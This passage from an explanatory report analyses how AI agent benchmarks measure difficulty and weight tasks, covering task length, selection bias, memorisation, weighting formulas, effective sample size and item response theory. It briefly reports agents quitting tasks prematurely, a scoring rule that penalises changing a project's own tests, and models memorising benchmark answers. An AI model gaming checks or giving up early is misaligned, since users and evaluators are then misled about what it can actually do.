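Longer lists in the prompt accounted for much of the drop. Doubling the length of the lists lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 11.5 points, even though it had to return only 24 results. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell to about the level of a short task. A long task can therefore be harder from the beginning, before any mistakes have built up. These models weren't working as agents, and nobody has run the same test on research tasks, but a paper with twice as many instructions and data files could have a similar effect.

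### What length leaves out

Tasks that take people equally long can differ in how messy they are. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messier than a typical benchmark task, such as a limited resource, an unfamiliar situation or the need to coordinate with others in real time. They gave each of the longer tasks in METR's suite one point for each feature it had. With each extra point, agents' average success rate fell by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted.

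The tasks averaged 3.2 points for messiness and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If so, much research is messier than any task they used to measure how messiness affects agents. Agents were less successful on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and the tidier ones.

Agents also fail by stopping too soon. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, and sorted them by cause. o1 abandoned the task prematurely in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4, although it repeated an action that didn't work in only two, compared with 12 for GPT-4. ReplicationBench's agents had the same weakness, often submitting long before the time limit. An agent that gives up early will do worst on long tasks even if it makes few mistakes per minute,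 and developers might correct this without improving its scientific or programming skill.

An analyst working with METR's data tried to find out which task features explain the variation in agents' success that task length doesn't. The analyst had GPT-5.4 explore each of the longer tasks and judge about 25 mostly yes-or-no features, such as whether an agent could easily check its own score or had to come up with new ideas. The analyst then compared four recent models' success on each task with what their time-horizon curves predicted.

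Almost none of the features made a clear difference. Models did slightly better than expected on tasks that needed only known approaches, but after a correction for the number of features tested, this was barely significant on one of three measures and not significant on the others. The confidence intervals were wide, the model's judgments were imperfect, and nearly all the tasks were software tasks that a program could mark. The analysis therefore gives little reason to doubt the effect of messiness, which Kwa and colleagues found by adding up many features that might each be too weak to detect alone.

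### Do people and models struggle with the same items?

Researchers can also give people and models the same questions and check whether both find the same ones hard. The available comparisons use language tasks rather than research tasks, and they measure how often people succeed or agree, not how long they take.

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with nine language models at classifying texts, ranking documents by relevance and rating the similarity of sentence pairs. Models tended to score higher on datasets where people also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.52. That figure comes from only 19 combinations of task and language, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. It also doesn't show whether people and models find the same individual questions hard.

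Low human scores in this comparison can also reflect a poor answer key. On a dataset that assigns one emotion to each message, people scored 45.8%, and the annotators often disagreed. El Assadi and colleagues cite a message about feeling "indecisive and spontaneous", which has no obvious single label. A model can outscore people on such a dataset by learning how its creators tended to label messages, without understanding emotions any better.

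*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) found no reliable link between how hard schoolchildren's short answers are for humans to mark and how hard they are for models to mark. Hardy combined 890 results from earlier studies and measured human difficulty by how closely human markers agreed with each other. The estimated relation between this and how closely models agreed with the human marks was close to zero. But the studies all used the same ten questions, and the 95% interval, from −0.27 to 0.28, is wide enough to include a moderate relation in either direction. The type of question mattered more, with models agreeing less with human markers on reading questions than on science questions.

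Word puzzles allow a closer comparison because they have one intended answer each. For *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote Dutch puzzles with three clues to a single word. For example, *advocaat* is the answer to clues describing a football coach, an alcoholic drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer. Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles. The table shows how often two models solved the puzzles, grouped by how many of the three people had solved them.

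| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Three | 57 | 55.8% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people failed, so human failure was a poor sign that the model would fail. But it still did worse on puzzles that were harder for people. Its odds of success were about 2.6 to 1 on the puzzles nobody solved and 20 to 1 on those everybody solved, nearly an eightfold difference. For Gemma 3 27B, a much weaker model, the difference was about fivefold. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score on the hardest puzzles therefore reflects its greater ability, and doesn't mean that different puzzles were hard for it.

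Three attempts per puzzle give a rough measure of human difficulty. If all 200 puzzles had been equally hard for people, all three attempts would still have failed on about 19 of them by chance. People and models had some difficulties in common because both did better when the answer was a word that appears often in Dutch newspapers.

Models also contain information about what people find hard. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear formulas to predict a problem's difficulty from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads the problem. The best predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings based on human results for competition mathematics, and 0.58 with ratings based on other models' results for school mathematics. The problems also differed, so the source of the ratings may not explain the gap. A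 model whose activations indicate that a problem is hard may still solve it.

### Do models struggle with the same tasks as each other?

If two models fail different tasks, no single difficulty rating can perfectly predict how both will do. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) report an example from Toptal, a company that supplies freelance experts. Engineers wrote 100 requests for changes to software projects they knew well, and seven models attempted each request five times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their scores on individual tasks correlated at only 0.42. On 14 tasks they differed by at least 40 points, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and Astra on six.

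Luck between runs explains little of the disagreement between the two models' scores. The published variation between runs implies that averaging more runs would raise the correlation only from 0.42 to about 0.44. The models have different strengths, which limits how well any single rating can account for both sets of scores. With a correlation of 0.42, a single rating can explain at most (1 + 0.42) / 2 = 71% of the variance in both. Only a rating derived from the two models' own scores could reach that limit, so one based on human judgment would almost certainly do worse.

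Some score differences have more to do with a task's rules than its difficulty. Certain tasks give zero to any solution that breaks an essential condition, such as a rule against changing the project's own tests. On one such task, about cancelling scheduled jobs, Opus 5.5 scored zero in every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%, even though its overall score was less than half that of Opus 5.5.

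The results also suggest that Ord's constant rate shouldn't be applied to an agent's own actions. Opus 5.5 took a median of 160 steps per run and Astra took 33, but their scores were similar. Within each model, longer runs scored about as well as shorter ones, with correlations between steps and score from −0.15 to 0.17. If every action carried the same risk of ruining the attempt, longer runs should have scored clearly worse.

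On tasks closer to scientific research, agents are more alike in what they find hard, at least when results are averaged over whole topics. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduced Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. An agent receives a paper with one figure removed and has an hour and part of a graphics processor to rerun the experiment and recreate the figure. If the original experiment was too large, the agent must design a faithful smaller version. An AI judge then scores the code, the figure and how the agent worked.

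Every agent scored lower on more recent papers. The order of topics by score was also consistent across the standard agents, with papers on language models among the hardest and those on classical statistics and machine learning the easiest. Falck and colleagues suggest that recent papers are harder because the models' training data contained less about them, and because their experiments use more computing power, which makes them harder to scale down. Neither reason would necessarily make a task slower for a human expert, but nobody timed people on these tasks, so newer papers may be harder for people too.

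Training can also make a task easier for agents without changing how hard it is for humans. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, a small model that directs OpenAI's Codex coding agent, on Replica's machine-learning tasks. On scientific papers from fields Faraday hadn't trained on, Faraday scored about 8% higher on average than Codex working alone. Rewriting Codex's instructions over 24 rounds produced no meaningful gain. Codex could evidently do parts of the work that it failed at when it had to plan the replication itself.

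### When selection and memory hide the relation

Designers who keep only the tasks that current models fail can make human difficulty look less important than it is. They discard most short tasks because models find them easy, so the short tasks that remain are unusually hard for models.

In an invented example, a designer starts with 100 short, 100 medium and 100 long tasks. An existing model solves 90, 50 and 10 of them, and the designer discards every task it solved. A new model can solve everything the old one could, plus a few more of each length:

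| Task length | New model's success on all 300 tasks | Tasks kept | New model's success on tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 95% | 10 | 50% |
| Medium | 65% | 50 | 30% |
| Long | 20% | 90 | 11% |

The gap between short and long tasks shrinks from 75 percentage points to 39, even though human time matters just as much in the kind of work the benchmark represents. The existing model would score zero on tasks of every length.

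This kind of selection affects real comparisons. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their final 100 tasks to be difficult for frontier models. This removed many tasks that the two leading models would both have completed, which probably lowered the correlation between them. Holmes and Schmitt excluded one version of GPT-5 because its developers had run it on only seven problems, all of which the basic models had failed, so its results couldn't be compared with the others. Dropping tasks that every model or no model solves can also mislead. When Zhao simulated this on METR's data, the estimated shift rose by 0.15 to 0.32 doublings, enough to make a rising failure rate look much closer to constant.

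Memorised answers weaken the relation between difficulty and success by adding successes on hard tasks. A model that has memorised a solution can reproduce it however long the work took its author. Suppose a model would complete 90% of short tasks and 10% of long ones by working them out, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the tasks at each length. Its success rates become 93% and 37%, and the gap falls from 80 points to 56. Faulty tests can narrow the gap by the same amount. If the model has memorised nothing, but the tests for 30% of the tasks at each length reject every correct solution, its success rates are 63% and 7%.

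Both problems have occurred on a large scale. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after every frontier model it tested could reproduce the official solution or exact details of some problems. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. To make memorisation less likely, the engineers behind ExpertCrowd-SWE wrote changes that nobody had published, and Toptal has kept 76 of the 100 tasks private.

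## How are difficulty weights set, and when do they change a ranking?

Difficulty weights change an agent's score only if the agent does better or worse on the tasks with larger weights than on the others. A short formula gives the exact size of the change and the condition for two agents to swap ranks. It holds whether the weights come from expert ratings, human time, prices or the failures of other agents.

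### The effect on one agent's score

As before, s_i is the agent's score on task i and w_i is the task's weight. The covariance measures whether large weights go with high scores or low ones:

Cov(w, s) = mean(w × s) − mean(w) × mean(s)

Each mean runs over all the tasks. The covariance is negative if the agent tends to score lower on tasks with larger weights. The unweighted score, S, is mean(s), and the weighted score, S_w, is mean(w × s) / mean(w). Dividing every term by mean(w) therefore gives

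S_w − S = Cov(w, s) / mean(w)

The earlier agent scored 0.9 on easy tasks, 0.4 on medium and 0.1 on hard, with weights of 1, 2 and 3. The mean of weight times score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.667, and the mean weight times the mean score is 2 × 0.467 = 0.933. The covariance is the first minus the second, or −0.267. Dividing it by the mean weight of 2 gives −0.133, which is the change from the unweighted score of 0.467 to the weighted score of 0.333.

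Only the ratios between the weights matter. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the score unchanged, because the covariance and the mean weight both grow tenfold. Adding ten to every weight turns 1, 2 and 3 into 11, 12 and 13, which are nearly equal, so the weighting has little effect. The covariance stays at −0.267 but the mean weight rises from 2 to 12, which puts the weighted score only 0.022 below the unweighted score.

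Agents usually do worse on tasks that people rate harder, so a weighted score below the unweighted one is normal and doesn't point to a particular weakness. A weighted score above the unweighted one would be more surprising, because it would mean the agent did better on the tasks rated harder. Perhaps the ratings were poor, or the agent had seen the answers to some of the hard tasks.

ReplicationBench weights tasks within each paper, so the formula applies to each paper separately, and the change in the benchmark score is the average of the per-paper changes. A paper whose tasks all have the same rating contributes nothing to the change. The four Abacus tasks are the hardest set in the benchmark, but their ratings are nearly equal, so they account for almost none of the fall in any model's weighted score.

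### When two agents swap places

Suppose agent B is weaker than agent A on easy tasks but stronger on the others, and each bin has the same number of tasks:

| Bin | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Unweighted score | | 0.467 | 0.450 |
| Weighted score | | 0.333 | 0.367 |

A leads by 0.017 on the unweighted score, but B leads on the weighted one. Weighting lowers A's score by 0.133 and B's by 0.083, so A loses 0.050 more than B, enough to erase its lead. Equal drops would have left the gap unchanged. Two agents can therefore change places only if their success falls at different rates as the weights rise, and the difference is large enough to cancel the unweighted lead.

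Small changes to the weights or the scores can change the ranking. A and B would tie with weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.4, and steeper weights with equal steps between them would put B ahead. But if A scored 0.50 on medium tasks instead of 0.40, B would take the lead only with weights steeper than 1, 2 and 3, because at those weights both agents would score 0.367.

An agent that scores highest at every difficulty level ranks first under any set of positive weights. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score in all three bins of the customer-management benchmark described earlier, so it would stay first whatever the bins' weights.

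Weighting hardly changed the ranking on ReplicationBench because it lowered the models' scores by similar amounts. In the revised results by Ye and colleagues, each of the seven models lost 0.02 or 0.03, so only models with nearly equal unweighted scores could swap places.

Agents that swap places are often too close to rank with confidence under either score. If A and B each made one pass/fail attempt at 111 tasks, 37 in each bin, and all the results were independent, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.056 unweighted and 0.058 weighted. Neither A's lead of 0.017 nor B's lead of 0.033 would be good evidence that one agent was better.

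### Fixed ratios and human time

The simplest scheme gives each difficulty bin a fixed weight, such as 1 for easy, 2 for medium and 3 for hard. Readers can check the arithmetic, and an error in one task's rating usually changes its weight by only one step. But the designer chooses the ratio between the weights, and labelling a task "hard" doesn't imply that it should count exactly three times as much as an easy one.

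Human time gives the ratio a meaning. If the weight is the number of hours a person needs, the weighted score is the share of the total human working time that the agent's completed tasks represent. The cost is that long tasks dominate. Take one task at each of seven lengths, from 15 minutes to 16 hours with each twice as long as the last, and an agent with a two-hour time horizon and the typical slope on METR's tasks. Its expected chances of success run from 86% on the shortest task to 14% on the longest:

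| Weight | Expected score | Share of weight on the 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 14% |
| 1 to 7, one step per doubling | 37% | 25% |
| Human time | 24% | 50% |

The weighting in the middle row is similar to using a logarithmic rating as the weight, as ReplicationBench may do. Weighting by the time itself lowers this agent's score by another 13 points.

Errors in the time estimates also carry over directly into the weights. With errors as large as those in METR's advance estimates, a four-hour task could easily be given the weight of a 16-hour task. If the weight were the number of doublings of the estimated time instead, the same error would add only two to the weight.

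### Prices

SWE-Lancer weights each job by what a client paid for it. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes it as over 1,400 software jobs from the freelance website Upwork, worth $1 million in total, or roughly $700 each on average. When a benchmark adds up the payments for the jobs an agent completes, one $10,000 job counts as much as a hundred $100 jobs.

A job's price only partly reflects its difficulty. It can also depend on how urgently the client needs the work, how many freelancers are available and how well each side bargains. METR found no significant relation between a SWE-Lancer job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 completed it. If an agent's success is unrelated to price, the covariance is close to zero, and the agent's share of the money will be close to its share of jobs completed. The total earned still shows how much paid work the agent did, but the difference between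 the two shares wouldn't show whether it struggled with difficult jobs.

*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* introduces a benchmark of over 1,100 freelance-style programming tasks whose estimated prices average about $306. Price is already an imperfect measure of difficulty, and weighting tasks by an estimated price adds the error in the estimate.

### Observed pass rates

*InfraBench* sets each check's weight to 1.1 minus its pass rate. If 5% of attempts pass the hardest of eight checks and 93% pass each of the others, the hardest check has a weight of 1.05 and the others 0.17 each. An agent that misses only the hardest check then scores 1.19 / 2.24 = 0.53, compared with 0.875 if all checks had equal weight.

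Failing one check can sharply lower an agent's score on a task. One task is based on an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a shared registry. The agent must restore the service and then remove the marker showing that the incident is still open. Strong attempts passed 14 of the 15 checks (93%) but left the marker in place, and 11 of the 18 agents tested, including the strongest, averaged only 0.50 on the task.

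The choice of agents to test can change the scores considerably. Suppose a task has two checks, and agents like P pass only the first while agents like Q pass only the second. With two agents of each kind, both checks have a weight of 0.6 and every agent scores 0.5. With three agents like P and one like Q, the weights become 0.35 and 0.85. P's score falls to 0.29 and Q's rises to 0.71, although both pass the same checks as before. Five of the 18 *InfraBench* agents run versions of Claude, so checks that Claude models tend to pass have lower weights than they would if fewer Claude agents had been tested.

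The designers calculated the weights once and then froze them, so testing a new agent won't change the old scores. This keeps later comparisons consistent, but the weights still depend on the original 18 agents.

The share of perfect attempts is a useful comparison for the average score because it doesn't depend on the weights: an attempt that passes every check scores 1 under any positive weights. The same four agents lead on both measures in the same order, starting with Claude Fable 5, which averaged 89.2% and made a perfect attempt 77.8% of the time. The order differs below them, where Claude Opus 4.8 has the fifth-highest average but made fewer perfect attempts than Kimi K3 or Gemini 3.6 Flash.

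*InfraBench* also labels its 12 tasks easy, medium or hard independently of the agents' results, but each task counts equally in the final average.

### Weights for importance

Some weights that look like difficulty weights measure importance instead. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. They worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 pass/fail requirements, arranged in a tree for each paper, with the main results at the top branching into smaller and smaller requirements. Each requirement is weighted by its importance relative to the others on the same branch, which need not reflect how hard it is to implement.

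Each branch's score is the weighted average of the items below it, so a requirement's final weight also depends on how finely the authors divided the work around it. Suppose a paper has two equally important results, one divided into 50 equally weighted requirements and the other into five. Each of the 50 is worth 1% of the total score, and each of the five is worth 10%. Needing more steps therefore doesn't make a result count for more, as it would if every requirement in the paper had the same weight.

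The more important requirements can still be the harder ones. Matching the paper's reported result is often harder than writing a piece of code, and Starace and colleagues included the coding requirements partly to give credit for progress towards the result. They also released a simplified version that grades only the code, which in effect gives zero weight to running the code and matching the results. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this version. Its scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, and the line relating them implies a score of about 25% on the full benchmark.

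The covariance formula applies to these weights too, so an agent that does worse on the more important requirements has a lower weighted than unweighted score, whatever the reason. The gap between the two scores indicates whether the agent did worse on harder requirements only if the weights measure difficulty.

### A comparison that used weights of 1, 2 and 3

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) used difficulty weights in *The Last Human-Written Paper* to compare two ways of giving research to an agent. They propose replacing the conventional paper with a structured folder called an Agent-Native Research Artifact, which holds the paper's claims, code, settings, raw results and a record of failed attempts. One agent received the artifact, and the other the paper as a PDF together with its code. Both ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the test compares source materials rather than models.

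The agents worked on ten subtasks for each of 15 PaperBench papers. Of the 150 subtasks, 50 were easy (such as setting up a model), 49 were medium and 51 were hard (such as training models and comparing methods). A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded 1,743 requirements as met, partly met or not met, without information about which materials the agent had used.

The score is

Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i m_i

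where s_i is the number of points the agent earned on subtask i, m_i is the maximum number, and w_i is 1, 2 or 3. A subtask's real weight is therefore its difficulty weight multiplied by its maximum points. An easy subtask worth ten points counts for more than a hard one worth three.

| | Artifact | PDF and code | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85.1% | 80.2% | 4.9 |
| Medium | 68.5% | 62.9% | 5.6 |
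| Hard | 54.5% | 46.0% | 8.5 |
| Average of the three levels, counted equally | 69.4% | 63.0% | 6.3 |
| Difficulty-weighted score | 64.4% | 57.4% | 7.0 |

Weighting lowers both scores, as expected from the formula, and slightly widens the gap between them. The artifact scores higher with or without weighting, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of 1, 2 and 3 as weights.

The artifact multiplied the odds of success by about 1.4 on both easy and hard subtasks, and by about 1.3 on medium ones. Its gains in percentage points rose with difficulty, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that it helps most on hard work, but a success rate of 80% leaves less room for improvement than one of 46%. Weighting hard tasks more heavily gives more credit for a percentage-point gain on them, even when the gain is no larger in odds.

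The statistical evidence is weaker than reported. Liu and colleagues report p = 0.028 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the weighted scores for the 15 papers, which uses the size and direction of each paper's difference. But the scores they list for each paper average 61.6% and 56.0%, not the reported 64.4% and 57.4%, and the same test on those scores gives a p-value of about 0.12. The text also describes one reinforcement learning paper as a clear win for the artifact, while the table shows a loss. Liu and colleagues report p = 0.039 for the artifact's eight wins and two losses, but an exact two-sided test on those counts gives 0.11.

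The artifact agent also had an advantage. Liu and colleagues built the artifacts partly from PaperBench's expert marking schemes, which list settings that the papers leave out, and then graded the agents against requirements from the same schemes. Some of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from how the artifact organises it.

### How many tasks still count

Putting more weight on a few tasks makes a score depend more on luck with those tasks. If the results on different tasks are independent and equally variable, with variance σ², the variance of the weighted score is

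σ² × Σw² / (Σw)²

An ordinary average of m tasks has a variance of σ² / m. The weighted score is therefore as precise as an unweighted score based on

m = (Σw)² / Σw²

tasks, called the effective number of tasks. With equal weights, m is the actual number. The 150 subtasks in the artifact study have an effective number of about 129 under weights of 1, 2 and 3, ignoring differences in their maximum points, so those weights cost little precision.

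Steeper weights cost much more. The revised ReplicationBench has 111 tasks, with eight at levels 8 and 9. If the benchmark pooled all its tasks instead of scoring each paper first, several ways of turning the ratings into weights would give these results:

| Weight of a task | Effective number of tasks | Share of weight on the eight hardest | Standard error compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
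| Equal | 111 | 7% | 1.0 times |
| The rating, 1 to 9 | 90 | 15% | 1.1 times |
| Doubles with each level | 21 | 55% | 2.3 times |
| Grows 2.5 times with each level | 13 | 71% | 2.9 times |

If each task's weight equals its rating, the weights sum to 452 and their squares sum to 2,276, so the effective number of tasks is 452² / 2,276 ≈ 90. The last row approximates weighting by human time, if level 1 means five minutes and level 9 means three working weeks. A score weighted this way would be about as precise as an unweighted score on 13 tasks.

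Adding even longer tasks wouldn't solve the problem. If a benchmark has the same number of tasks at each level and the weight doubles from one level to the next, the effective number of tasks stays below three times the number per level, however many levels there are. To make the score more precise, the designer has to add more tasks at the highest levels, where they cost the most to write and time.

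The true effective number on ReplicationBench would be even smaller, because four of the eight hardest tasks are closely related Abacus tasks. Those four would carry about 32% of the total weight if weights doubled with each level, or 43% if weights were multiplied by 2.5 with each level.

Assuming equal variance can overstate the loss of precision from weighting, because an agent that completes 5% of hard tasks has less variable results on them than on tasks it completes half the time. Weighting also increases the gap between two agents if they differ most on hard tasks, which can outweigh the loss of precision. In the example with agents A and B, the gap doubled in size and changed direction, while the standard error hardly changed.

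### When the worst results carry the weight

The kind of average a benchmark uses can give a few tasks most of the weight, even if the benchmark assigns no weights. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 498 tasks in which they had to make real scientific software run faster. An agent's result on a task is its speed-up divided by an expert's speed-up. If the expert made a program five times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the result is 0.24.

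The final score is the harmonic mean of an agent's results, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/r, where r is the result on each task. This equals a weighted average in which each result has a weight of 1/r, so tasks with lower results count more. Because the weights depend on each agent's own results, they differ between agents and aren't difficulty weights.

Ma and colleagues chose the harmonic mean as the standard way to average speed-up ratios, and counted any result below 0.001 as 0.001 so that near-zero results wouldn't dominate the average. The limit is too low to prevent this. For example, an agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and scored 0.001 on one would get a final score of 498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33.

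The penalty for a failure also depends on the expert's speed-up. If an agent's changes break the program's tests, the benchmark scores it as if it had changed nothing, so its result is 1 divided by the expert's speed-up. Failing a task on which the expert doubled the speed adds 2 to the sum, while failing one with a 500-fold speed-up adds 500. The second task may have been no harder, since a single inefficient line can sometimes cause a very large slowdown.

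Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, measured how much the worst tasks affected the scores of eight models from 2025 and early 2026. The ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of each model's score weight. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 0.225, but a single task with a result of 0.00134 accounted for a third of its score weight. Without that task, it would have scored about 0.34.

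The low scores therefore understate typical performance. Claude Opus 4.6 has an official score of 0.155, but its median result is 1.006, so it roughly matched or beat the expert on half of the tasks.

Chen and colleagues then raised the minimum result from 0.001 to 0.5, so that the worst possible failure would add 2 to the sum instead of 1,000. Six of the eight models changed rank, and eight of the 28 pairs swapped order. Opus 4.6 rose from third to first, Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, and GPT-5 fell from second to fifth. Chen and colleagues don't propose 0.5 as the correct value, and a user who cares most about avoiding severe slowdowns might prefer the original rule. But the official ranking alone doesn't show whether a model leads because it did better on most tasks or because it avoided a few terrible results.

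Chen and colleagues also compared the SWE-fficiency ranking with that of GSO, a similar benchmark of 102 tasks that scores each task as pass or fail, depending on whether the agent matches the expert's speed. The two official rankings disagree on nine of the 28 pairs. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the number fell to six. The scoring rule therefore explains some of the difference, and the choice of tasks probably explains much of the rest.

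Ma and colleagues argue that the differences in rank reflect real differences in ability, because repeated measurements of the same solutions changed the scores by less than 0.5%. This shows that they timed the programs consistently, but each agent attempted each task only once, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change if the agents tried again. One task carries a third of a model's weight, so a second attempt at it could change the model's score considerably.

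The choice of average also changes how newer models rank. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) compares each agent's program with the starting program and counts a wrong or slower one as no improvement, so a failure adds no more than 1 to the harmonic sum. GPT-6 Astra has the highest Score@1, which ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean, but Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean, a speed-up of 2.13 times. The geometric mean gives more credit for very large speed-ups. Increasing a speed-up from 10 to 100 times doubles a task's contribution on a logarithmic scale, but raises the share of running time saved only from 90% to 99%.

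### Reweighting by subject

Changing how much each subject area counts can also change how agents rank, even when the weights aren't based on difficulty. *Dual Exam* (2026) tested ten agents on 1,088 items in four areas. Its main score counts every item equally, so each area's weight is its share of the items: 48% for physical tasks such as navigation, 23% for digital, 18% for social and 10% for scientific.

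When the researchers gave each area a quarter of the weight instead, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score rose from 18.4 to 23.2, moving it from sixth place to second. Equal weights helped it because it averaged about 15 on the physical tasks and 11 on the digital ones, but 23 on the social and 44 on the scientific. Qwen 3.8 Max, which does better on the physical tasks, fell from fourth to sixth. The *Dual Exam* researchers caution that these changes don't establish that one agent is significantly better than another.

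A difficulty-weighted score can hide the effect of an agent's strength in one subject. If the tasks rated hardest come mostly from one subject, the weights also favor that subject, and an agent that is good at it will rise in the ranking. ReplicationBench avoids much of this problem by weighting tasks within each paper.

GPT-6 Astra came first under both sets of weights in *Dual Exam*, scoring 31.3 and 32.5. It leads in all four areas except the social tasks. If the other three areas shared the remaining weight equally, the social tasks would need about 70% of the total for another agent to overtake it.

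## Should harder tasks count for more?

Whether harder tasks should count for more depends on what the score is meant to estimate. If it is meant to estimate an agent's underlying ability, the standard theory of test scoring gives no reason to weight tasks by difficulty. If it is meant to estimate the share of useful work the agent can do, weighting tasks by hours or value can be sensible, provided the tasks resemble that work. If it is meant to show whether the agent has reached a capability that matters for safety, the hardest relevant tasks need a separate score.

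### Estimating ability

The Rasch model, described earlier, gives an agent of ability θ this probability of completing a task of difficulty b_i:

P_i = exp(θ − b_i) / (1 + exp(θ − b_i))

Let x_i be 1 if the agent completes task i and 0 if it fails. The model assumes that, for an agent of given ability, the result on one task doesn't affect the result on another. The probability of the agent's whole set of results, called the likelihood, is then the product of the separate probabilities:

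L(θ) = exp(θ Σ x_i) × exp(−Σ b_i x_i) / Π (1 + exp(θ − b_i))

Only the first factor contains both the ability θ and the results, which appear there only as Σ x_i, the number of tasks completed. The second factor depends on which tasks the agent completed, but not on θ, so it doesn't affect the estimate of θ. The denominator is the same for every agent that attempts the same tasks. Two agents that complete the same number of these tasks therefore get the same ability estimate, and an agent that completes more gets a higher one.

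In the Rasch model, the number of correct answers is what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom explain in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* that it contains all the information needed to estimate ability, so the scorer can ignore which items a person got right. They add that the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer derived the Rasch model from this sufficiency requirement and a few general assumptions. The result also holds for repeated runs, because independent runs of one model on one question reduce to a count of correct answers, as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes.

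Under the Rasch model, two agents with the same total get the same ability estimate, even if one of them completed a harder task. Completing a hard task is more impressive than completing an easy one, but that agent must also have failed an easier task that the other completed. In the model, the surprising failure exactly cancels the surprising success.

Take five tasks and two agents, X and Y. The last column is needed only for a second model, described below.

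| Task | Difficulty b | Difficulty weight | Agent X | Agent Y | Discrimination a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | Pass | Pass | 1.0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | Pass | Fail | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | Pass | Fail | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | Fail | Pass | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | Fail | Pass | 0.5 |

Both agents complete three tasks, so both have an unweighted score of 0.60 and an estimated ability of 0.59. The difficulty weights give X a score of 6/15 = 0.40 and Y a score of 10/15 = 0.67, but if the Rasch model is right, this gap does not reflect a difference in ability. Under the model, X's results are also exp(4), or about 55, times as probable as Y's at any given ability.

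Weights that add no information make the score noisier. For an agent of ability 0 on tasks like these five, weights of 1 to 5 make the score about as informative as an unweighted score on 14% fewer tasks. If the weights double from one task to the next, the figure is 40%.

Difficulty does matter when agents attempt different tasks. The estimated ability is the value of θ at which the expected number of successes, Σ P_i, equals the actual number. If the five tasks in the table were all one unit harder, an agent that completed three of them would get an estimate of 1.59 instead of 0.59. This correction applies to the whole test, and every task in it still counts equally.

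### When tasks differ in discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that all tasks separate strong agents from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops that assumption by giving each task a discrimination, a_i:

P_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i (θ − b_i)))

The chance of success rises steeply around the task's difficulty when a_i is large, while strong and weak agents do about equally well when a_i is near zero. The first factor of the likelihood is now exp(θ Σ a_i x_i), so the sufficient statistic is the sum of the discriminations of the completed tasks. The difficulties again appear only in factors that don't contain both the ability and the results. The statistician Allan Birnbaum published this theory in 1968. *Microstate Response Model* (2026), which derives several scoring rules from one general model, likewise obtains weights proportional to discrimination for this model and equal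 weights for the Rasch model.

Weighting the tasks by the discriminations in the table gives X a score of 4.5/6 = 0.75 and Y a score of 2.5/6 = 0.42. Their estimated abilities are 0.67 and −0.61. X is now clearly ahead because Y's two extra successes came on tasks that separate agents poorly. The difficulty weights had put Y ahead.

Weighting tasks by difficulty would be a reasonable substitute for weighting them by discrimination if harder tasks separated strong agents from weak ones better. An expert's estimate of how long a task takes a person doesn't show whether they do. A task can be hard because it requires skill that only the strongest agents have, or because its instructions are ambiguous and strong agents fail it almost as often as weak ones. The two-parameter model would give the first kind of task a large weight and the second a small one, even if both take a person ten hours.

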